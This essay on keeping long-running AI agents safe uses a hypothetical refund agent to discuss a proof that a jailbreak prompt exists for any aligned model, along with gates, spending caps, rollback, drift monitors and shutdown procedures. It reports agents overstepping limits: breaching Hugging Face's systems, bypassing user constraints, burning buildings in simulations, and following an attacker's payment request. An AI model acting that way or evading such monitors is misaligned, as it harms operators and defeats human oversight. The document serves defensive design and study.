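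Here P is the probability the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are its probabilities under the ill-behaved and well-behaved sources, and α is the ill-behaved source's initial weight. Alignment training makes α small. As the model reads a prompt, the weights shift towards whichever source gives the prompt a higher probability.

The proof assumes that the sources remain distinguishable. For sentences drawn from the ill-behaved source, the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under that source to their probability under the other must average more than some fixed β. Each such sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved source by about e^β. Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they studied. If β = 5 and the ill-behaved source starts with a weight of α = 1 in 10,000, its weight rises to about 1.5% after one sentence, 69% after two and 99.7% after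 three.

They prove that, however small α is, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved source. A sufficient length for that prompt, in sentences, is

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

where ε is how close the behaviour must come to that of the ill-behaved source. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the attack but does not rule it out. Neither does generating several answers and choosing the best. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, a few sentences from a version trained to misbehave were enough to turn the original model, close to the length the theory predicted.

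Making the ill-behaved source a thousand times rarer lengthens the required prompt by fewer than two sentences when β is 5, because α appears inside a logarithm. Better training therefore adds little protection against an attacker who can write the ideal prompt, but making the source that much rarer could reduce the expected number of unwanted acts a thousandfold for an agent doing ordinary work.

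The theorem proves that a harmful prompt exists, but not that an agent will encounter it. If an agent in the same framework reads only its own output, the weight of the ill-behaved source, averaged over many runs, stays at α at every step, just as the average share of refunds stayed at 10% in the simple copying model. By a standard result in probability theory, the chance that this weight ever reaches one half is at most 2α, or 1 in 5,000 here, however long the run. If the ill-behaved source always issued unauthorised refunds and the other never did, these refunds would accumulate at a constant average rate to an expected total of 0.6 per run, all of it from the one run in 10,000 that was ill-behaved from the start.

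Wolf and colleagues show that a model's well-behaved replies in a conversation give it some protection. The replies shift the weights towards the well-behaved source, so an attacker needs more text to overcome them. The paper's estimates for Llama imply that the attacker needs roughly 1.5 to 3 extra hostile sentences for each sentence of reply. The proof guarantees that attacks of this length succeed, but shorter ones may also work.

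None of this proves that ordinary long runs are safe. A refund agent also reads messages from customers, some of whom are dishonest, and text that nobody intended as an attack may still resemble the ill-behaved source. Real models are also more complicated than a mixture of two sources. We therefore need experiments, such as the ones with planted errors, to find out whether an agent's slips compound.

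Akkil and colleagues also cite two results about filters. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue that no procedure can decide in every case whether the meaning of an output is permissible, and Ball and colleagues (2025) prove that filtering prompts is computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Filters are usually part of the software around the model, so these results limit system-level safeguards too. They do not apply to a gate that compares a refund with €100, because the gate does not have to interpret text.

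Another limit is how much training can raise a model's score on a measure of good behaviour for a given amount of change from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates this limit and finds that generating several answers and keeping the best comes close to it. Developers can use this limit to judge how efficient their methods are, but it does not imply that some fixed level of misbehaviour must remain.

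### Is any amount of improvement enough?

Satya Nitta claims that no amount of model-level safeguards would keep agents predictable, but agents don't need to be predictable in every respect. Nobody can predict exactly how the refund agent will word 6,000 decisions, but the retailer only needs it to pay the right people. In the same interview with Mishra, Nitta made the weaker claim that language models alone are not enough as the core control layer of an autonomous system, and acknowledged that the choice of model can have a profound effect on long-term behaviour.

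Whether a model is good enough depends on the risk the operator will accept. To keep the chance of an unauthorised refund below 1% per run, the retailer needs a per-step rate about 60 times lower than the refund agent's. Two more improvements as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would lower the rate by a factor of about 158. Refund decisions may not improve as quickly as behaviour in a sandbox, and the retailer would still need to verify such a low rate, but no theorem rules out achieving it.

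Researchers who work on models make more modest claims than either extreme. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods are not sufficient on their own, and do not expect them to prevent reward hacking in training environments that encourage it. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. AISI argues for oversight on the grounds that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended.

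The case for system-level safety depends only on this last point. It holds even if models do not get worse during long runs and training can still improve them. If the harm expected from the model alone is more than an operator can accept, other parts of the system have to prevent the excess, and a better model reduces that excess. To limit 1,000 agents to a total of ten unauthorised refunds a month, gates would have to stop 98% of the present model's attempts. If the rate of attempts were 12.6 times lower, they would have to stop 79%.

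## Limits built into tools, memory and permissions

Engineers had to build safe systems from unreliable parts long before language models existed. Their theories of how accidents happen, which come from power stations, ships and aircraft, suggest where a retailer should limit its agents.

### How accidents happen when nothing breaks

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents whatever precautions their designers take. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part soon affects many others, leaving operators little time to respond. Extra safeguards add complexity and can themselves cause accidents, as at Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

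A single refund agent without notes is loosely coupled, because one wrong refund doesn't affect the next claim and a manager can pause the agent at any time. If 1,000 agents share notes and issue instant payments, one bad note could affect many refunds before a person reads it. Perrow's theory predicts unforeseen accidents in the larger system, but not how often they happen. The analogy with a reactor is also imperfect, because the retailer can copy its agents and simulate a bad day thousands of times.

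In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, meaning spare parts and backup systems. Designers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters, and a retailer could get similar slack by holding each refund for a day.

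Accidents can also build up gradually. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, until normal practice reaches the edge of what is safe. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people in charge of loading, schedules and docking each tried to save money in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect. Several layers of protection can hide this drift toward the edge, because if one layer stops working, the others still prevent an accident.

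Rewards can push an agent in one direction too, but a language model doesn't get tired, and its weights don't change during a run. Rasmussen's theory applies more directly to the people around the agent. For example, a manager whose gate has caught nothing for six months will be tempted to switch it off.

The engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a controller that acts on a process and uses feedback to choose its next action. An accident happens when the system fails to enforce a safety constraint, which can occur even if every part works as specified. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software's requirements did not mention these signals, so the software interpreted them as a sign of landing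 and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The refund agent's feedback has a similar flaw, because customers praise wrong refunds and rarely report them. But nobody can tell from a language model's weights how it will decide a claim, whereas engineers can read an autopilot's rules. An agent that writes its own scripts can also take actions that the analysts never considered.

### A hazard analysis of the refund agent

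System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies STAMP to a particular design. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. They then draw the system as a set of control loops and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action, and a model misreading the policy belongs among these causes rather than among the hazards.

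The retailer wants to avoid three losses: paying money it doesn't owe, leaving customers without money they are owed, and exposing private data. The matching hazards are an approved refund the policy does not authorise, a valid claim left undecided, and personal data in a message to the wrong person. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the system must not approve a refund the policy does not authorise".

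In the control structure, a manager sets the policy, the agent decides claims, and the payment tool instructs the bank. Feedback comes from the order database, the carrier, the bank and customers. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe if the controller omits it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.

| Unsafe action by the refund agent | Possible cause | Constraint |
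|---|---|---|
| Never decides a valid claim | The carrier's record is missing | Any claim still open after three days goes to a person |
| Pays for a parcel that the customer signed for | A note presents one exception as a rule, or a script skips the signature check | The payment tool rejects the refund unless a manager has recorded an exception |
| Pays the same claim twice | The bank's confirmation arrives late | Each claim has a number that the bank accepts only once |
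| Pays before a manager approves | Compaction removed the instruction to wait | The payment tool checks for approval in a record that the agent cannot edit |
| Keeps paying a monthly credit after the problem has ended | Nobody set an end date | Every repeating credit stops after a fixed period |
| Sends one customer's address to another | The context contains two similar cases | The email tool accepts only data from the recipient's own orders |

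A better model could remove some of these causes, but it would not restore a missing carrier record. None of the constraints depends on the agent remembering a rule.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to real designs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts in a user's calendar. In one example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The researchers used this loss of privacy to define a requirement for the agent's emails, then turned the requirement into a rule that software can enforce. The rule stops the agent from emailing private data to anyone who doesn't have access to that data. Their scheme has four tiers of rules, which block an action, require it, allow it or ask the user to confirm it.

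*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) considers an agent that flags suspicious conversations for staff to read. In one scenario, the agent learns that flagging every use of a certain term, as instructed, would produce more false alarms than the staff can handle. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself performs hazard analysis, and ties each of the 29 resulting principles to a place in the code that enforces it. Such analyses identify ways a system could fail but don't measure how often it would.

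### What each limit acts on

The expected loss is the expected number of unauthorised refunds, np / (1 − m), times their average cost. Different limits reduce different parts of this product, such as the per-step rate p or the average number of further slips each slip causes, m.

| Limit | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on tool calls | p and m, for acts it can recognise | Wrong acts that meet its conditions |
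| Narrow, expiring permission | The range of possible acts, and how long they stay possible | Misuse within the permission |
| Cap on spending or rate | The total cost | Wrong refunds below the cap |
| Delay before an act takes effect | The cost of errors that someone finds in time | Errors that nobody looks for |
| Checkpoint and rollback | Errors carried forward in files and context | Effects outside the system |
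| Review and expiry of memory | m, where notes carry the influence | Influence through scripts and customers |
| Fresh start | m, where the context carries the influence | Influence through notes, scripts and customers |

### Gates on tool calls

The simulated towns of Akkil and colleagues had both gates and written rules. The software let agents vote only at the town hall, and no argument from an agent could change that. A written rule banned arson, but the software didn't enforce it, and agents burned buildings.

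In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on a simulated airline-service agent. The agent's tools would carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Four gates, which compared each proposed change with the booking records, raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a single test, so a much stronger model still attempted forbidden changes. The gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules.

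The four gates differed greatly in accuracy. All 161 of one gate's rejections were correct, and that gate produced nearly all of the improvement, while only 5% of another's rejections were correct. Retailers therefore need to check each gate separately, since a good average can hide a gate that mostly blocks legitimate work.

A language model can translate a written policy into gates, but its translations contain serious errors. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. For example, the instruction to authenticate users before any action became a ban on every tool, including the ones that authenticate users. The NOMOS system repairs or rejects such rules with simple checks on what each tool does and what inputs it accepts. It then replays recorded runs to find rules that would block successful work.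 During development, the replay exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in successful runs.

With the finished gates, the share of changes that broke the tested parts of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent still made 113 permitted changes, compared with 119 without the gates, so the gates were not simply blocking nearly everything.

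A gate helps more when errors compound, because it also stops some of the slips that earlier slips cause. With m = 0.8, the refund agent makes 3 unauthorised refunds per run on average. If a gate stops 80% of attempts, whatever the kind of claim, it cuts p to a fifth of its value and m to 0.16, and the average falls 21-fold, to 0.14. If the gate instead misses certain kinds of claim altogether, each refund it misses can lead to others of the same kind, so m stays at 0.8 for those claims and the average falls only fivefold, to 0.6.

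A gate prevents fewer violations when the agent keeps trying after a rejection. In the earlier example of a task with no permitted solution, the persistent agent broke a rule in half its runs. If a gate stops 80% of the violations and the agent tries again after each rejection, 17% of runs still end in one. Ending the task at the first rejection would lower this to 10%, but it would also end some tasks that the agent could have completed another way.

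*guardscope* (2026) stresses that a gate can check only the actions that pass through it. If one of the refund agent's scripts can reach the payment service directly, a gate on the refund tool won't stop it. Moving the gate to the payment service covers both routes, but that service may have no record of whether the customer signed for the parcel. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) makes the general point that a check depends on the information available where it runs. The retailer would have to send the carrier's record with the payment request.

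Engineers must also decide what happens when a gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead, so that a bug in a gate would not stop legitimate work. For payments that are hard to recover, blocking the call would be safer.

### Permissions and running totals

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an analysis of agents that make payments, recommends spending caps, time limits, approved recipients and a way to revoke access in an emergency, with the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. The refund agent could receive a separate permission for each claim, which would let it pay only the card the customer used for the order, up to the order's price. Each permission would expire after 15 minutes, so a leaked one would soon be useless.

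Short permissions can expire while an agent waits for approval. If a manager takes two days to approve a refund, a 15-minute permission issued at the start will no longer be valid, and engineers may respond by making every permission last a month. Issuing the permission after the approval avoids the problem. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that allows an action, denies it or requests confirmation. The harness can deny some operations before it applies the ordinary rules, so that a broad permission doesn't override a strict prohibition.

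Even a perfect limit on single actions can permit a large loss. A gate that allows refunds of up to €100 would let the agent pay €99 at each of its 6,000 steps, or €594,000 in a month. The agent could also split a €450 refund into five payments of €90. To prevent this, the software has to keep running totals for each order, customer and agent, and for all the agents together.

Suppose the refund agent normally pays 40 valid refunds a day, worth €1,400 in total, and the retailer caps its spending at €2,000 a day. On a normal day, this leaves at most €600 for unauthorised refunds. Even if every refund were wrong, the retailer could lose no more than €60,000 in 30 days. But with 1,000 such agents it could lose €60 million, so it also needs a cap on their combined spending. Caps can also limit speed. In the earlier case of an American retailer whose system sent more than 18,000 false notices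 in under six hours, a cap of 100 emails an hour would have limited the number to at most 600.

If €100 remains in a budget and two agents request €100 at the same moment, both requests may pass unless the software checks and reserves the money in a single operation. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, does this for daily, weekly and monthly spending totals. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another also gives up part of its budget, so they can't both spend the same money.

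Agents are poor judges of their own budgets. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five leading models and found that they were too optimistic and recognised failure late. Software outside the model should therefore track spending. It can check a refund before paying it because the amount is known, but the cost of a call to a language model is known only afterwards. For such costs, *Agent Contracts* (2026) concludes that a budget can block further calls but can't prevent a single call from overspending. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) requires an agent that exhausts its budget to stop, ask for help or roll back.

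A budget can cover estimated harm as well as money. *CASEL* (2026) keeps a running total of estimated harm for the whole run. Before each action, the software adds the action's estimated expected harm to the total and holds the action back if the total would exceed the budget. If every estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm at that step, the expected total harm from the allowed actions stays within the budget. This follows because expected values add up even when the steps are not independent.

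Compounding can break that condition. If a bad note raises the refund agent's error rate tenfold while the estimates stay the same, the ledger counts only a tenth of the real expected harm. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares the remaining budget with an estimate of unusually bad outcomes instead of average ones. This leaves more margin but still relies on an estimate. A spending cap keeps working during drift because it counts what the agent actually spends.

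### Delays, rollback and fresh starts

If the retailer holds every refund for 24 hours, it can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves. Customers wait a day longer, and the delay helps only if a person or another program checks the refunds in that time.

Agents need a way to undo some actions after they take effect. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. Database engineers have long prepared a compensating action for each step of a long process. If a later step fails, the compensating actions for the completed steps run in reverse order. SagaLLM, a system that *POLAR* discusses, has a language model write these compensating actions in advance. A compensating action may still fail to restore the original state. For a refund, for example, it is a request that the customer return the money,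 which the customer may ignore.

A checkpoint is a saved state to which the agent can return. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together. Restoring only the files would leave the mistaken reasoning in the agent's context. It also keeps a record of lessons from earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request a rollback when, for instance, it keeps repeating actions without progress. The refund agent would rarely make this request, because its worst decisions bring five-star reviews, which look like signs of success.

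Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a payment, and if the checkpoint was saved before the payment, the agent may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call takes effect exactly once. The retailer needs the unique claim numbers from the hazard analysis before it can roll back safely.

Restarting an agent clears its context but does not reverse changes in the outside world. The agent then needs the payment database to spot repeat claims, and its spending counter must carry over between restarts. If the counter reset each time, an agent started five times in a day could spend five times its daily limit.

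### Expiry and review of memory

When notes expire, bad precedents have less time to cause further errors. For example, if a bad note raises the refund agent's error rate from 1 to 6 in 10,000 while it stays in memory, the rate returns to 1 in 10,000 when the note expires.

| The note lasts | Further slips it causes (m) |
|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 2.5 |
| One week (1,400 steps) | 0.7 |
| One day (200 steps) | 0.1 |

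If notes expire after a week, m falls below 1, so each chain of errors eventually dies out. This is a calculation, and real notes will vary in their influence.

Expiry dates on notes can fail when the agent condenses its memory, because an old precedent then reappears in a new note with a new date. Each summary should keep the date and source of the oldest case behind it. Expiry also deletes useful lessons. A manager's standing instructions should not expire and belong in a separate record. Scripts also need review dates, because a flawed script can outlast every note about it.

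Even if the retailer reviews notes before the agent stores them, some bad ones will get through. Deleting a bad note does not reverse the refunds it has already caused. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, distinguishes between restoring a memory, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any of these. The retailer could record which notes were in the agent's context when it paid each refund, so that staff would know which payments to check if a note later proved wrong.

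### What a proof can establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always has a certain property. For example, a gate might record the day's total refunds and pay a new one only if the total would stay at or below €2,000. The total starts at zero and no payment can take it over the cap, so by induction it never exceeds €2,000, whatever the model does and however many steps it takes.

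The proof applies to the real payments only if every payment goes through the gate, the software checks and updates the total in one operation, and no refund can be negative. An early version of Concordat accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget while handing work to another. In the refund gate, an entry of −€500 would allow another €500 of real refunds. The proof about S would still be correct, but S would no longer equal the amount paid out.

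Doshi and colleagues checked their calendar rules with Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were in place. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. They tested a formal model rather than a working agent, and the search does not cover longer runs, whereas the induction does.

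A proof about the software can establish that the agent never pays a refund when the carrier's record shows a signature and no manager has approved an exception. It cannot establish that each refund is deserved, because the signature may be a neighbour's and the manager may be mistaken. When Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on a banking agent that attackers tried to manipulate, it blocked every payment to the attackers' accounts. In 8 of 288 runs, however, the agent followed the attacker's request to pay someone the account holder had paid before. The policy permitted these payments, so a proof that the gate enforced the policy would not have revealed the problem.

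### The price of limits

Limits make agents less useful when they block legitimate work. In the same banking tests, but without attacks, the agent completed 79.2% of its tasks with no defence and 70.8% with NOMOS, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be chance. One task was to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. NOMOS blocked the payment because an attacker could have written that number. Progent, a rival system that writes new rules for each task, cut completion to 62.5% and still let 5.6% of attacks succeed. Progent's developers report a much smaller drop in completion with a different model, from 79.4% to 76.3%, while attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

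Savings from a cap can be misleading for the same reason. In the *APEX* (2026) experiments, spending rules cut an agent's total costs by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the rules blocked those that would have gone over budget. Lower spending is a benefit only if the blocked requests were worth less than they would have cost.

When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate gate can raise mostly false alarms. The refund agent pays 1,200 valid refunds a month. A gate that wrongly blocks 1% of them would turn away 12 honest customers a month. If it also stops 80% of unauthorised refunds, it catches about one every two months. The manager would have to review about 25 valid claims for every real catch, and might reasonably conclude that the gate is a nuisance. Asking people to confirm more actions has a similar problem because, as Doshi and colleagues note, people who get frequent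 requests learn to approve them without looking.

Rasmussen's account of gradual migration is most useful here. After Christmas, the retailer may double the daily cap to clear a backlog and forget to lower it. Nothing goes wrong for months, so the higher cap becomes normal. Progent partly guards against this by requiring approval to loosen its rules, though they can tighten automatically. Temporary increases could also expire automatically, so that someone has to justify renewing them.

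Rasmussen recommends making the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people who work near them. For the retailer, this could mean a weekly report of how often each limit blocked an action and how close the agents came to each cap. Telling an agent clearly why an action was rejected helps it find a permitted alternative, but an agent that knows about a €100 threshold can also learn to stay under it by paying €99.

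## Watching whole runs and stopping them

Gates and caps enforce rules that engineers wrote in advance. A monitor reviews what the agent has done so far, and can also look for problems that no rule describes. It prevents harm only if someone or something then stops the agent, and the losses depend on how long that takes.

### What a monitor of whole runs does

A judge that sees only one payment by the refund agent can check it against the agent's notes, but it can't detect that a note has turned a manager's one-off exception into a rule. To detect that, it would also have to compare the payment with the manager's original message.

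*PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 recorded runs, is designed to address two weaknesses of earlier tests. Judging each step separately misses risk that builds up over the run, and judging only the finished run is too late to prevent harm. A useful monitor therefore reassesses the run so far after every step.

*SafetyDrift* describes a simple monitor of this kind. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can never fall during a run, because an agent cannot undo having read a password or used a tool. Twelve rules use this record to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to each of the others in one step. Applying these frequencies five times in a row gives the chance of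 a violation within five steps.

That chance depends heavily on the task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration, the chance was below 5% at every level. When the chance passes a set threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent, ask a person or suggest a safer alternative.

In 72 test runs, this monitor detected 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. But the choice of tasks explains most of the monitor's success. Across the whole dataset, all 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 data-handling runs and only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged all 200 research, communication and data-handling runs, without looking at any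 actions, would have detected 97% of violations and wrongly flagged 12% of safe runs. The researchers also labeled violations with the same method the monitor uses to assess risk, which gave the monitor an advantage over the language model.

### OpenAI's safeguards

After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor for more open-ended work. The monitor reviews the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor intervened. Users need this history to judge whether a paused run should continue.

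The company also built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, because tests are most useful when they resemble real runs in content and length. It reports that improving results on these tests made the model behave more safely in use.

To test the monitor and other safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity. It published no counts, and the model did not necessarily misbehave the same way each time. The incidents had also guided the design of the safeguards, so the replay is weak evidence of how they handle new problems.

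One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so its low severity was partly luck. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but several weeks is too short to rule out rare failures.

### Detecting slow drift

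An agent can also drift as small problems slowly become more frequent, with none serious enough to justify a pause. Suppose a monitor normally flags 1 in 1,000 of the refund agent's steps as doubtful, and the rate then rises to 1 in 200. The manager would see one flag a day instead of one every five days, and could easily overlook the change.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, can detect this kind of change. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the method to industrial quality control. The monitor keeps a score, starting at zero, and updates it after every step. A flag is five times as likely after the change as before it, so each flag adds ln 5, or 1.61. A step without a flag is slightly less likely after the change, so it subtracts 0.004. The score never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

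In 1,000 normal steps, one flag typically adds 1.6 and the other steps subtract 4.0, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the change, five flags add 8.0 and the other steps subtract 4.0. The score then rises by an average of about 0.00406 per step. If the retailer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 steps, it can set the threshold at ln(100,000), or 11.5. The average delay before detection is then roughly

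ln(100,000) / 0.00406 ≈ 2,800 steps

or 14 days for the refund agent. This is an approximation. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general formula, which becomes more accurate as false alarms become rarer. Here it is cautious, because a threshold of 11.5 causes fewer false alarms than the retailer accepts. Lowering the threshold until false alarms come exactly once per 100,000 steps would cut the delay to about 1,100 steps.

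The delay depends strongly on the size of the change. The table uses the same formula, with the test adjusted to each new rate.

| Flag rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to | Average delay in steps | Days for one refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 30,000 | 149 |
| 1 in 200 | 2,800 | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 820 | 4 |
| 1 in 20 | 78 | Less than 1 |

A doubling would usually go undetected for the agent's whole month. A cleverer analysis of the same flags would not help much. Mathematicians have proved that no test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay, provided that the steps are independent and both rates are known. The differences between the towns in Emergence World were visible within a week, but they were far larger than a doubling.

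Combining data from many agents helps if they drift together, as they might after reading the same bad note. The retailer's 1,000 agents take 200,000 steps a day, so 2,800 steps pass in about 20 minutes. But if only one agent drifts, a fivefold rise in its flags raises the combined rate by 0.4%. The retailer therefore also needs a separate test for each agent. At one false alarm per 100,000 steps, the 1,000 tests would together produce two a day.

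The test detects changes in behaviour, so it can reveal compounding but not accumulation. If the agent has made unauthorised refunds at the same rate since its first day, the score should not rise. The score can also rise without drift, for instance when harder claims arrive after Christmas.

### What a delay can cost

A spending cap puts an upper limit on what a delay can cost. If the refund agent can pay out at most L a day and the retailer stops it after T days, the total loss is at most

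L × T

because no single day's loss can exceed L. With a cap of €2,000 a day, a 14-day delay could cost up to €28,000. On normal days the limit would be €8,400, since valid refunds leave only €600 of the daily cap.

T must include the time staff take to decide and cut off the agent, as well as the time to detect a problem. Since 14 days is only the average detection time, some problems will take longer to detect. The retailer can set a firm limit on the loss by making the agent's payment permission expire every week unless a manager renews it. If nobody renews it, the loss is at most €14,000, even if the monitor never raises an alarm. The formula covers only harm that counts toward the cap, so it leaves out leaked addresses and honest customers whom the agent turned away.

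Detection has sometimes been slow. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and the company detected suspicious internal activity on July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that one of the breaches by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months. If the refund agent went unchecked for the 72 days that Anthropic took to discover the false police tip, it could lose at most €144,000. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

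An early alarm doesn't help if staff let the run continue. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, two weeks before the breach, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to severe alerts. Under the plan in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. It is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responded. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, although this estimate benefits from hindsight. According to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training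 new models to improve safety*, the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring to more of its systems.

Pausing by default would lose the retailer little working time. Two false alarms a day, each stopping one agent for 30 minutes, would lose one of the 24,000 agent-hours available each day. A system where one pause stops every agent would lose far more.

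A pending US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also let government officials order companies to shut down models that endanger life or the economy, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*.

### What stopping requires

An operator who stops an agent needs to leave its work in a safe state. If the retailer switches off the refund agent during a payment, the customer may receive the money while the claim stays open, and an employee may then pay it again. A safer procedure would block new payments, record the outcome of any already under way and pass open claims to staff. Stopping some systems, such as one that orders a hospital's medicines, is dangerous unless people are ready to take over.

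Someone with the authority to stop the agent must also be available to do so. If the night manager has to wait for a director to wake up, those hours count towards T. A manager who expects blame for every false alarm will also hesitate.

The next requirement is to revoke the agent's access everywhere. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated work, uses another service to keep redirecting them. The article recommends that organisations practise revoking authority from every delegated process, confirm the result with independent records and make sure staff can continue essential work without the AI.

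To stop the refund agent, the payment service must reject requests from the agent, its scripts, its scheduled jobs and any agents it has started. The retailer should check the bank's records to confirm that payments have stopped, because a message from the agent is weak evidence.

A prepared organisation can stop agents quickly. Eurasia Review reports that AISI detected unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test on July 28, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

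Staff then have to repair what the agent did before it stopped. The best estimate of when the change began is the last time the cumulative-sum score was zero. If the alarm comes on day 20 and the score was last at zero at the end of day 6, staff can start with the roughly 560 refunds since then instead of all 800. They also need to find the note or script responsible before they restart the agent, or it will repeat the mistake.

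### Why human review weakens at scale

People cannot read everything a large group of agents does. At 30 seconds per step, reviewing the 200,000 steps the 1,000 agents take each day would require 208 people working eight hours each. If reviewers read only flagged steps and 1 in 1,000 is flagged, they have 200 steps to read a day, which takes 100 minutes. When flags rise to 1 in 200, the work takes more than eight hours, so reviewers are most rushed when the agents are drifting.

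*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation". Long before a visible failure, reviewers can come to trust the output too much, become fatigued by repeated requests, and eventually lose the skills and knowledge they need to oversee it.

Reviewers of AI-written code seem to have become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' contributions to open-source projects in 2025. They compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the change.

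Yu and colleagues interpret this mainly as habituation, but they cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, since all four agents they compared received updates that year. Comments could also have fallen even if reviewers read every line, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve code than when they ask for changes. The study did not measure how many faults the reviewers missed. A retailer could measure this by occasionally mixing claims it knows are invalid into its reviewers' work.

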